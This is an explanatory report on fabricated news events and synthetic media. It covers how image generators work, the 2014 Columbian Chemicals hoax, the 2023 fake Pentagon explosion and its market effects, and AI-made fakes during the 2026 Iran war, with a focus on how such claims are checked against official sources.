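# Fabricated news events: how synthetic images and video spread during breaking news, and how they are checked against official sources

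## What a fabricated news event is and what a check must establish

A fabricated news event is one that did not happen but that someone presents as real, usually with a picture or clip as proof. Typical subjects are explosions, attacks, fires and collapsed bridges. People fabricated news events before generative AI, but AI models have made the pictures easy to produce. The best-known early case was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023.

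Fact-checkers now routinely encounter AI-made material. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of the checks published by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. That share includes invented speeches by politicians as well as invented events. Full Fact also chooses which claims to check, so the figures are a better measure of its workload than of how common such claims are online.

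### The terms

Synthetic media means images, video or audio produced wholly or partly by an AI model, such as the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues distinguish AI-generated content, which is new, from AI-altered content, where someone changes existing material to give it a different meaning. An image of a flood made from a text prompt is AI-generated, while a real photograph of a street with smoke added by AI is AI-altered.

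Full Fact uses "deepfake" narrowly, for a copy of a person's likeness that appears to speak or act. The EU AI Act uses it more widely, for convincing imitations of existing persons, objects, places, entities or events. This report uses the wide sense because many fabricated events show no identifiable person. Here, a deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person or scene doing or being something it never did or was. The AI-made images of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport, which Reuters debunked in 2024, fit this definition although they don't depend on anyone's likeness.

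Misattributed footage is a genuine recording that someone presents as showing a different place, time or event, such as a clip of an old warehouse fire reposted today as a missile strike in another city. Because no AI is involved, software that looks for signs of AI should find none.

Disinformation is false or misleading information from someone who knows that it is false, most often spread for political or social effect, while misinformation comes from someone who does not know. A man who generates a picture of a burning hospital and posts it as news to discredit the government is spreading disinformation. If his neighbour believes it and forwards it to warn her family, she is spreading misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put hoaxes, scams and clickbait in a separate group because their makers want money or amusement. Anyone checking a claim can usually leave motive for later,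 because it does not affect whether the event happened.

### How a model makes or alters a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Engineers start with a very large collection of captioned pictures, mix each picture with random noise in varying proportions, and train a neural network to undo the mixing. Flow matching, one of the newer versions, has the simplest mathematics:

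x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

Here x is the picture, ε is random noise of the same size, and t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture x_t, the value of t and the caption, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, computes that direction for the user's prompt, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. The result is a new picture of the kind that tends to go with such a caption. A prompt for a news photograph of smoke beside a government building therefore produces an image with the framing, light and grain of a news photograph.

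Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that flow matching reaches high quality in fewer steps than older methods. Many systems also save computing by working on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network turns back into pixels. Video models extend the procedure to a series of frames, so that objects keep their shape and move plausibly from one frame to the next. Shirvani says the main bottlenecks are long-range coherence, control over motion and much higher computing demands. To animate a real photograph, the user supplies it as the starting frame and describes what should happen next. In a fake explosion made this way, the buildings and parked cars come from a real place, and the model adds the fireball.

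There are two main ways to alter a still photograph, both covered in the short history of editing methods in *VDE Bench* (2026). In inpainting, the user marks a region and the model fills it. At each step, the program restores the original photograph outside that region, with a matching amount of noise added, so that the new part fits its surroundings. Inversion works on the whole frame. The program runs backwards from the real photograph to the noise that would have produced it, then forwards again with a changed description, which largely preserves the composition. Commercial tools now hide these steps behind a conversation, in which a user uploads a photograph, asks for smoke over the roof, and then asks for a garbled shop sign to be repaired.

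Two features of the generators on sale in October 2026 matter especially for checking. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses both, based on the developers' descriptions rather than tests. Some generators can search the web for reference material, so a picture of an invented incident may contain the correct street sign or company logo. A correct background is therefore weak evidence that the event happened. Generators also accept reference images, up to fourteen in Google's Nano Banana Pro, and can keep people and objects consistent across outputs. Several "witness photographs" of one scene can therefore agree because one person made them all from the same references.

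### Two questions, and how their answers combine

A check must establish whether the event happened and whether the file is a record of it. People often confuse these two questions, taking a genuine-looking clip as proof of the event or a fake clip as proof that nothing happened.

| The file is | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| a genuine recording of the event | ordinary news footage | impossible |
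| a genuine recording of something else | misattributed footage of a real event | misattributed footage as proof of a fabricated event |
| synthetic, or altered in what it shows | a fake picture of a real event | a synthetic picture as proof of a fabricated event |

If a checker establishes that an event did not happen, the file cannot be a genuine record of it. But proving that a picture is synthetic does not settle whether the event happened, because synthetic images also circulate during real events. Wu and colleagues cite examples that circulated during a confrontation in Northern Ireland in 2026.

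Knowing how a video was made is not enough to judge a post, because a post can correctly label its video as AI-generated and still falsely report an emergency. In China, someone published an AI-generated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, with a label stating that AI had made it. No bridge had collapsed, and the authorities put the publisher in administrative detention despite the label.

The use of AI does not by itself disqualify an image or video. A photographer may take a genuine picture of a fire and clean up the background with an AI tool, and the result can still be a record of the fire. A check must establish whether the file shows the claimed event, at the claimed place and time, without changes that matter to the claim.

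In practice, the first question is often easier to answer with confidence. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 Full Fact checks of content with possible AI involvement, and all 112 claims were in some way false. The fact-checkers stated without qualification that AI was involved in only 33 cases, and called it almost certain or used an equivalent phrase in another 13. For the remaining 66 they wrote "likely" or "possible", or gave no estimate. So they could reject a claim without knowing how its picture was made. The sample somewhat overstates how often they reach a verdict, since Full Fact tends to drop investigations that end inconclusively.

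### The Columbian Chemicals hoax of 2014

A news event can be fabricated without synthetic images. On 11 September 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received a text message falsely warning of a toxic fume leak at a nearby plant and urging them to take shelter. The plant, near Centerville, made carbon black and belonged to Columbian Chemicals, a subsidiary of the Indian-owned company Birla Carbon. Within hours, elaborate fake evidence of the leak appeared online.

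*Media Hacking* (Borthwick, 2015) includes a reconstruction of the campaign by the data scientist Gilad Lotan. A new Wikipedia user had written an article about the explosion that linked to a 30-second YouTube video. The video was filmed off a television, which showed a smoking building and fighters of the Islamic State group (ISIS) reading a message. A Facebook page for a non-existent outlet called "Louisiana News" announced that ISIS claimed responsibility. The page's makers had been posting ordinary stories there since August. Twitter accounts shared a doctored screenshot of CNN's home page, and the campaign peaked at about one tweet a second. Adrian Chen, who investigated the campaign for *The New York Times Magazine*, said in WUTC's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015) that the accounts aimed their posts at reporters, media outlets and politicians.

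The same day, Birla Carbon issued a brief *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release* (2014), which said that the text message was untrue, that there had been no gas release, explosion or other incident, and that the police had been told. In Talk Radio 960 AM's *Legal repercussions for those who call in hoaxes on 9/11 anniversary*, a Louisiana State Police spokesman warned that such hoaxes are a federal offence. It was possible to know that the plant was intact without examining the video frame by frame or finding out who made it.

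Finding out who made the hoax took much longer. Lotan could see that many of the Twitter accounts were Russian, but in March 2015 he still did not know who had directed them. Three months later, in PBS News Hour's *Why are Russian trolls spreading online hoaxes in the U.S.?*, Chen traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that paid people to post under false identities. He linked the same group to false reports of an Ebola outbreak and a police shooting in Atlanta.

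The hoax did not spread far, and its hashtag never trended. Lotan attributes this to the false accounts having almost no real followers, so that they were mostly addressing each other, while a separate cluster of accounts around the New Orleans newspaper *The Times-Picayune* debunked the story. Kodama (2015), in *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax*, an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, counted nearly 5,000 posts from nearly 1,000 authors, directed at 267 different profiles. None went to the parish sheriff or the governor of Louisiana, to whom frightened residents would have written. Kodama suggests that the hoaxers had good reason to avoid these officials, who could expose them at once. Better pictures would probably not have helped much with either the lack of real followers or the risk of exposure by officials.

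### Weighing a denial

An official source is a body with responsibility for a place or event and direct means of knowing what happened there, such as a fire service or a rail operator. A denial from one is strong evidence but not proof, and Bayes' rule gives a way to state how strong. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that an event happened mean one chance of yes for every four of no, which is a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

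odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a resident who has just received an alarming text puts the odds of a real explosion at 1 to 4. The fire service then denies it, and such a denial is 50 times likelier if nothing happened than if something did. The likelihood ratio for "the event happened" is therefore 1/50, and

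1/4 × 1/50 = 1/200

Odds of 1 to 200 are a probability of 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

The factor of 50 is only an illustration. It would apply if a fire service publicly denied 80% of false reports and mistakenly denied 1.6% of true ones, since 1.6/80 is 1/50. If the service mistakenly denied 8% of true reports, the ratio would be 1/10, the odds that the explosion was real would be 1 to 40, and the probability would be about 2.4%. The strength of a denial thus depends heavily on how rarely the source denies true reports. A denial from a plant owner with a reputation to protect may warrant a smaller factor than one from a fire service, and a denial from an account that only looks like the fire service's may warrant none.

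The same calculation applies to pictures. Suppose 90% of true reports of explosions come with a picture in the first hour, and that when faking one took skill, only 9% of false reports did. A picture then had a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raised the odds that a report was true from 1 to 4 (20%) to 10 to 4 (about 71%). If cheap image generators raise the share of false reports with pictures to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a picture raises the probability from 20% to only 27%.

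Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new item is corroboration, meaning supporting evidence that does not depend on the post being checked. In Louisiana, the Wikipedia article pointed to the YouTube video, and the tweets, the Facebook page and the CNN screenshot all belonged to the same campaign. A reader who counted these five items as independent evidence would have become nearly certain that an explosion had happened, although the only source was one office in St Petersburg.

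## The Pentagon explosion image of 22 May 2023

On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large pale building spread on Twitter (now X) with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense in Arlington, Virginia. There had been no explosion, but American share prices dipped and recovered within about seven minutes. At 10:27 the Arlington fire department publicly denied the report. Bloomberg described the episode as possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved a market. But the timings below, all in US Eastern time, suggest that a false headline probably moved the market, and the picture's part in that is unclear.

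### Before ten o'clock

Journalists disagreed on where the picture first appeared. Bloomberg's report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral*, traced it to a Facebook account that also posted material related to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. The news agency AFP, in The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023), reported that the earliest tweet it could find came from an account that promoted QAnon and had shared disinformation before. Saliba (2023), in ABC News's *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, described a tweet from about 8:42 by an account that called itself a media and news organisation, but could not confirm that it was the first. WSB-TV (2023), an Atlanta station, attributed the picture to OSINTdefender, an account that follows military and security news.

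Most of these reports could be consistent with each other. The same person may have run the Facebook account and the QAnon account on Twitter, and the 8:42 tweet may be the one AFP found, but no report makes either link. The OSINTdefender claim has the least support because the other reports give a different origin.

ABC does not give a time zone for 8:42, but it probably means Eastern, since it is a national broadcaster writing about Virginia. If so, the picture was on Twitter for 84 minutes before share prices moved, and the stock market, which opens at 9:30, was trading for the last 36 of them. The Associated Press (AP), whose fact check MarketBeat published as *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023), found that the picture seemed to spread widely just after the market opened. None of the reports describes any effect on prices until accounts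 that cater to traders repeated the claim.

### From 10:06 to 10:27

The fullest reconstruction of the next twenty minutes is a *Washington Post* report, which The Day reprinted as *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*. The table combines the report's times with the market readings in CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion*. The S&P 500 index covers about 500 large American companies, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average covers thirty.

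| Time | Posts and officials | Share indices |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | The "Walter Bloomberg" account reports a large explosion, in text only; @financialjuice repeats the claim | S&P 500 up 0.02% on the day; the Dow starts to fall |
| 10:08 | @CheddarFlow repeats the claim | |
| 10:09 | | S&P 500 down 0.15% on the day |
| 10:10 | A fire captain in Arlington gets his first call about it | Dow about 80 points below its 10:06 level |
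| 10:11 | The "Bloomberg Feed" account posts the claim with the picture | S&P 500 positive again |
| 10:13 | | Dow fully recovered |
| about 10:15 | The captain concludes that the reports are false | |
| 10:17 | Walter Bloomberg: the account behind the report has deleted its tweet | |
| 10:24 | Walter Bloomberg relays a denial from a Pentagon spokesperson | |
| 10:27 | The fire department tweets the joint denial | |

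The anonymous Walter Bloomberg account imitates the terminal headlines of Bloomberg, the financial news company, but has no connection with it. It had more than 650,000 followers, and its false tweet had drawn 730,000 views by 1:50 p.m. @financialjuice had 386,000 followers and @CheddarFlow 150,000. The *Post* could not find out where Walter Bloomberg got the report, but the account's 10:17 follow-up points to another post on Twitter, and @financialjuice gave its origin as "TWITTER SOURCES". The three tweets therefore probably had one source, and none corroborated the others.

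The Twitter account Bloomberg Feed came to symbolize the episode because it looked like an official Bloomberg account and had a blue checkmark. Twitter once gave checkmarks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but under its new owner, Elon Musk, anyone could buy one with a monthly subscription. Bloomberg Feed had posted 224,000 tweets since the previous August, many of them retweets of the real Bloomberg, but had fewer than 1,000 followers. The S&P 500 had already recovered by the time the account posted the picture. Twitter suspended the account the same morning.

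Other accounts also posted the picture, but reporters gave times for few of these posts. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023), drawn from agency reports, mentions two tweets at 10:09 that gathered over half a million views within hours, but does not name the accounts. The financial site ZeroHedge and the Russian state broadcaster RT, which had more than three million followers, both posted the picture and later deleted it. Republic TV in India broadcast the picture, relying on RT's tweet, and then withdrew the story. Snopes (2023) writes that RT deleted its tweet within minutes, whereas Gizmodo (2023) writes that it took hours and that 38,000 people saw it. That count is low for such a large account, which slightly supports Snopes's timing, but RT's own statement gives no time.

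Cyabra, a company that analyses social media, told ABC that about 3,785 accounts had mentioned the false claim, dozens of them with checkmarks. It saw no sign that the accounts were coordinated.

### The denial

Captain Nate Hiner, who handled emergency communications for the Arlington fire department, was in a meeting when the 10:10 call came. He told the *Post* it took him about five minutes to realise the reports were false. His department's software alerts him whenever crews go out to a major incident, but it had sent no alert. A terminal that lists every active emergency call in the county showed no incident near the Pentagon. He then searched Twitter for eyewitnesses and found only the picture.

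After that he contacted spokesmen at the Department of Defense and the Pentagon Force Protection Agency, the police force that guards the building. The tweet went out seventeen minutes after the first call, so finding out took roughly five minutes, and contacting the other agencies and publishing took roughly twelve.

In the tweet, the fire department and the Pentagon's police acknowledged "a social media report circulating online about an explosion near the Pentagon". They denied, with "NO" in capitals, that any "explosion or incident" was taking place on or near the Pentagon's grounds, and said there was "no immediate danger or hazards to the public". They did not mention the picture or AI, and stated only what they were in a position to know, which was whether anything had happened.

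Bloomberg attributed the tweet to the Arlington police, but the copy embedded in the New York Post's *AI-generated photo of fake Pentagon explosion sparks brief stock selloff* (2023) comes from the fire department's account, and Hiner confirmed to the AP that it was authentic. Reports agree more closely on the time. Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns* also gives 10:27, and Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, puts it just before 10:30.

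A Pentagon spokesman also told AFP that "the Pentagon was not attacked today", and a Pentagon duty officer emailed Bloomberg that there were no reported incidents. Neither reply has a published time, so the earliest public denial with a known time is the one Walter Bloomberg passed on at 10:24.

The Pentagon's police retweeted the joint denial from an account with no checkmark. By 4 p.m. the retweet had 78,000 views, about a ninth of what the first Walter Bloomberg tweet had drawn more than two hours earlier.

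### How far prices fell, and the $500 billion claim

Published figures for the fall in the S&P 500 range from 0.17% to 0.3%. The smallest comes from CNN, which reported the index up 0.02% at 10:06 and down 0.15% at 10:09. Fox Business reported a fall of 0.26% over the same three minutes, and AFP reported that the index was 0.29% below Friday's close at its lowest. Bloomberg and the AP round this to 0.3%. The figures probably differ because a reading taken once a minute can miss a lower price in between. The Dow fell 80 points (85 according to the *Post*) from around 33,400, or about 0.25%, which is near the middle of the range. The AP also reported that gold and US government bonds briefly began to rise, as they tend to when investors are frightened.

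A much larger figure circulated at the same time. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, tweeted that the S&P 500 had fallen 30 points in minutes and called this "a $500 billion market cap swing on a fake image". The *New York Post* embedded the tweet in its story. KGTV's television fact check *Fact or fiction AI creates viral image of explosion at Pentagon* repeated both numbers, and *AI* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, equated a fall of 0.3% with about $500 billion.

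The total value of the companies in the index is enough to test this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q1 2023 Buybacks Again Tick up, As Sector Expenditures Shift* (2023) puts it at $34,342 billion on 31 March 2023. The index then rose 1.46% in April, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes April 2023* (2023):

34,342 × 1.0146 ≈ 34,843

The April figure must be adjusted to 19 May, the Friday before the hoax. Khan (2023) reports that the index gained 0.2% in May and ended the month at 4,179.83, so it began the month at about 4,171. The brokerage CAPIS gives Friday's close as 4,191.98, about 0.5% higher. The companies were therefore worth roughly $35 trillion when trading opened on Monday. The table uses these values to convert each reported fall into index points and dollars.

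| Fall in the S&P 500 | Who reported it | Index points | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | CNN | 7 | $60 billion |
| 0.26% | Fox Business | 11 | $91 billion |
| 0.3% | Los Angeles Times, MarketBeat | 13 | $105 billion |
| 0.72% | The Kobeissi Letter | 30 | $250 billion |
| 1.43% | nobody | 60 | $500 billion |

So the fall was worth about $100 billion at most, a fifth of the claim. DW's version would require the index to be worth about $167 trillion, nearly five times its real value. For comparison, the gain over the whole of April was about $500 billion. The Kobeissi figure is right only if the index fell 30 points, which no minute-by-minute account supports, and if "swing" means the fall plus the recovery. Including smaller companies outside the index would raise the total somewhat, but not nearly fivefold.

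Even the $100 billion figure is the drop in the total value of all the shares, calculated at the lowest price, and hardly any shares were traded at that price. People who sold at 10:09 lost a little to those who bought. Anyone who held on lost nothing, and the index closed on Monday at 4,192.63, slightly above Friday's close. Snopes rejected the claim of a massive hit to the market. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (2023) reported in its headline that markets had plummeted, but its text put the fall at 0.26%.

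### What stopped the fall

The false report very likely caused the dip, because prices turned down in the minute when Walter Bloomberg tweeted, and gold and bonds moved as they would after bad news. Wu and colleagues write more cautiously that the picture coincided with the dip, which is also fair, because a fall of 11 or 12 points is not large. In the overnight session after the hoax, CAPIS recorded a range of about 25 points in trading linked to the index and called it a middling night. Monday morning's fall was unusual for its speed.

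The picture's contribution is harder to judge. The first tweet from Walter Bloomberg had no picture, and the index was already recovering when Bloomberg Feed posted one. The picture may still have mattered earlier, by persuading whoever turned a tweet into a headline. But markets can react to a false headline without a picture, as they did after the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. In April 2025 the same Walter Bloomberg account spread a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The S&P 500 rose more than 7%, then lost nearly all of that gain once the White House called the report fake (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*).

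The S&P 500 recovered before the Pentagon's denial, although many accounts put the denial first. The index was positive again at 10:11, six minutes before Walter Bloomberg first hinted at a problem, thirteen minutes before that account relayed the spokesperson's denial, and sixteen minutes before the joint denial. At 10:11, Hiner had known about the report for one minute. A caption in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says the index rebounded after the Pentagon's denial, and KGTV says it rebounded once the picture was confirmed to be fake. Fox Business says the Dow recovered when news of the hoax surfaced at around 10:13, but that is two minutes after the time it gives for the S&P 500's return to positive territory.

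Some traders could have received private information sooner. The duty officer might have emailed Bloomberg, which sells news to traders, early on. But the email would have had to arrive within five minutes of the first headline, which is quick for a military headquarters. Someone may also have noticed that the original tweet was gone, since its author deleted it sometime before 10:17. Kertscher found that one Twitter user who had posted the picture withdrew the claim eleven minutes later, saying there seemed to be no evidence for it, but he doesn't say what time this happened.

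Invezz's *U.S. stocks briefly spooked on fake images of explosion near Pentagon* (2023) suggests a simpler cause: none of the major media outlets confirmed the report. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a confirmed attack on the Pentagon would have taken 3% off the index. A fall of 0.3% is then what one would expect if traders thought there was a one in ten chance that the report was true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Now suppose a real explosion there had an 80% chance of producing a second picture or an agency headline within five minutes, and a false report had almost none. Five minutes of silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2:

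1/9 × 0.2 = 1/45

Given the silence from reporters and passers-by, the chance that the explosion was real drops to about 2%, and the fall in stock prices it justifies drops to less than 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the silence would have been enough to undo most of the dip.

Automated trading may also help explain why the fall was quick and small. Adam Kobeissi, who edits The Kobeissi Letter, told the AP that programs now read headlines and trade on them within milliseconds. Nir Vulkan, an economist at Oxford, told DW that these fast programs have little money behind them, and that most of the money is in slower programs that hold positions for weeks and would ignore a move like this. If he is right, the fast programs sold a small amount within seconds and no larger sales followed. Pat O'Hare of the research firm Briefing.com, quoted by AFP, also thought machines had picked up the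 news, but that the fall was too small for news so bad. None of these reports cites trading records for those minutes, so how much each factor contributed remains a guess.

### How observers judged the picture

Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, tweeted that he was confident AI had generated the picture. He gave three reasons: the front of the building looked wrong, the fence merged into the crowd barriers, and nobody else was posting pictures, videos or first-hand accounts. Several newsrooms reprinted the tweet, including NPR (2023). Bloomberg reported that such doubts appeared before the official denials but did not give the number of minutes between them.

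His last reason, the lack of other witnesses, would apply even to a flawless picture. Arlington is busy on a Monday morning, and a plume that size would have been visible for miles. But the lack of witnesses was weak evidence at 10:07 and strong evidence only by 10:25. Hiner relied on the same absence when he looked for eyewitnesses.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the AP that the grass and concrete in the image faded into each other, that the fence was irregular, and that a black pole stuck out of the pavement but was also part of the fence. ABC noticed a streetlamp that stood both in front of the metal barrier and behind it. Farid also found that the building's windows did not match photographs of the Pentagon. Kertscher described the building as rectangular, and Hiner told the *Post* that no building in Arlington looked like it.

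The building in the picture is not the Pentagon, so the picture was not taken there, but that alone does not rule out a real photograph of a fire elsewhere. The streetlamp and the fence suggest that it is not a photograph of any real place, because solid objects cannot occupy space in that way. Farid told CNN that the errors in the fence and the building also suggest that a model generated the whole picture, because someone who pasted smoke into a real photograph would have left both intact.

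AI is therefore by far the most probable origin, though this is an inference from flaws in the image. No one has produced the original file, the prompt or the name of the program. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory told the *Post* that anyone experienced with Photoshop could have made the picture, and probably made it better. The only detector result in the coverage comes from Thompson (2023), in *Fact Check*, who ran two copies through a tool from the company Hive for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. One copy, posted by @WhaleChart, scored a 25.7% likelihood of being AI-generated, and a virtually identical copy, posted by @CBKnews121, scored 89.5%. Thompson took the higher score as confirmation and the lower as an error. But if small differences between copies can move the score by more than sixty points, the higher score is also weak evidence.

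### What nobody established

The picture's maker and motive remain unknown. Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff illustrates pitfalls*, noted that a manipulator would have had time to profit from the dip, but offered no evidence that anyone did. Vulkan thought that profiting from so short a move would be very difficult for anyone who had not caused it or known it was coming. The picture appeared during a dispute in Washington over the federal debt limit, when investors were already nervous, but nothing links the two. Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organisation Witness, told the *Post* that people sometimes post such things maliciously and sometimes only for the views.

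Some later accounts blame a deliberate attack. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) describes a "Market Bombing" attack in which bots boosted the post and automated systems bet against shares until prices spiralled downwards. However, Cyabra found no coordination, and the Dow was back where it started seven minutes after the first headline. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports "widespread panic", but Hiner's terminal listed no emergency calls near the Pentagon when he checked it that morning.

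## Who makes fabricated events, and how platforms spread and correct them

Nobody found out who made the Pentagon picture. Investigators know more about the fakes of the 2026 Iran war, because there were so many and some of the people who posted them worked openly for a government or were paid by the platform. The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military infrastructure and leaders, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. Because real strikes were happening, an invented one was easier to believe than an explosion in Arlington on a quiet Monday.

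### The fakes of the 2026 Iran war

By 7 March, a week into the war, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, estimated that the AI fakes it had found had been viewed hundreds of millions of times in total. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks, on platforms such as X, TikTok and Facebook, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The true number of fakes must be higher, since journalists can list only what they come across. The view totals overstate the audience because platforms count every display, including repeat views by the same person and views by people who spot the fake at once.

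The best-known clip showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire while a crowd ran from it. BBC Verify reported that it had tens of millions of views. AFP, in Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*, described one paying X account whose video of the burning tower had passed two million views, so BBC Verify's figure probably combines many copies. Another AI video, posted on 2 March, showed an Iranian aircraft confronting an American warship and drew more than seven million views within about three days. AI images of a burning ship also appeared after Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The United States said that the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged.

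Some fakes exaggerated strikes that had really happened. Iran hit the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain on 28 February. The next day the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted an AI-generated picture that showed much heavier damage. Someone who checked only whether Iran had struck the headquarters would have found that it had, and might have believed the picture too. People also presented photographs of a May 2025 explosion in Port Sudan as an attack on the American base in Djibouti.

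Investigators had seen a smaller version of this nine months earlier, when Israel began striking Iran on 13 June 2025. Within about a week, the three most viewed fake videos that BBC Verify had found had more than 100 million views between them, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. Emmanuelle Saliba of the analysis company Get Real told the BBC that nobody had previously seen generative AI used at scale during a conflict. One fake image showed dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv and reached 27 million views. Many fakes showed downed Israeli F-35 fighters. If all of them had been real, Iran would have destroyed 15% of Israel's F-35 fleet. Not all the fakes were made with AI. A clip of an F-35 being hit, which had 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator game.

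One expert's impression and data from X both suggest that AI fakes had become much more common by 2026. On 4 March, BBC Verify journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh said that the new Iran war might already have broken the record for AI-generated videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Brookings, an American research institute, analysed public data from Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to posts. Around the US election of November 2024, 1.5% of notes mentioned AI. In the two months around the start of the Iran war, the share was 7% to 8%, and users wrote more than 5,000 such notes after the war began.

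The Brookings figures count notes that users wrote, so they are an imperfect measure of AI-generated content. The search terms included "bot" and "Claude", which would also match complaints about automated accounts. Some notes also wrongly called genuine footage AI-generated, so part of the rise reflects increased suspicion.

### Governments and opportunists

Iranian state bodies and accounts close to them posted many of the war fakes. The AP found that accounts associated with the Iranian government had shared an AI video of a burning high-rise in Bahrain, according to The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026). The *Tehran Times* also published an altered Google Earth image as a satellite picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 people, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted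 a fake image of a child's blood-stained backpack in rubble. Earlier, during the 2025 war, the *Tehran Times* account posted one of the first AI scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv to go viral, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

Iran's motive is fairly clear. Its forces are much weaker than those of the United States and Israel, and Brookings argues that it gains if the damage looks worse than it is and Americans tire of the war. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, told the AP that state content tends to be better targeted because each video supports a specific claim about the war.

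Supporters of other governments used the same methods. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned network, posted videos that impersonated news outlets and intelligence agencies, including a warning to Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors. In June 2025 pro-Israeli accounts shared an AI video of Iranians chanting "we love Israel" in Tehran, and the Israeli military posted old footage of missile barrages as if it were new.

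Cyabra, the company that found no coordination behind the Pentagon picture, concluded that most of the AI fakes of the 2026 war served Iranian propaganda. Iran's government may not have made most of them, because many accounts spreading false material have no known link to it, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. People who want views have good reason to post Iranian victories whatever their politics, because a large audience hopes to see them.

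Fakes also reached the public through professional channels. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated. They came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other German outlets had also received the agency's pictures. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without disclosing their source. An editor had more reason to trust such a picture in a paid database than a user who saw it on X, even though it originally came from a party to the war.

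The opportunists are harder to count, since they rarely explain themselves. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company had identified a man in Pakistan who had hacked 31 accounts and used them to post AI war videos. He renamed the accounts "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the first strikes, so he seems to have been waiting for a war. Running 31 accounts gave him more chances for a clip to spread widely, and let him keep posting if X closed one.

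Official-sounding names work because readers take the accounts for official ones. An account called Daily Iran Military, which had a checkmark but no obvious tie to the authorities in Tehran, grew from just over 700,000 followers to 1.4 million between 13 and 19 June 2025. Tuquero, a PolitiFact reporter, found that posts from similar accounts during that war drew hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

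### What X pays, and the rule of 3 March

X shares revenue with users whose posts reach enough people and who have a paid checkmark, the kind Bloomberg Feed had in 2023. Payments grow with the views and reactions a user's posts attract, regardless of accuracy. Filming a real missile strike requires being near one, while an AI clip takes a few minutes to make, costs little or nothing, and is often more dramatic. The *Times* observed that real combat footage usually shows distant events at night, whereas the fakes looked like Hollywood films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles.

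404 Media (2026) quotes Bier's announcement of 3 March 2026 in full. Users who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and a second violation removes them permanently from the programme. X finds violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals that AI tools leave in files.

The rule takes away a poster's earnings from X but leaves the post up. Its wording covers videos, so it seems to exclude still images like the *Tehran Times* picture. It also seems to exclude video game clips, misattributed footage and any fabricated event outside a war. It cannot affect accounts that earn nothing from X, such as an embassy's.

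How far it deters the rest depends on what they stand to lose. Let r be what an account normally earns in a day, G the extra income from a fake, and q the chance that X catches it. A first offence costs 90 days of income, so posting the fake pays if

G > q × 90 × r

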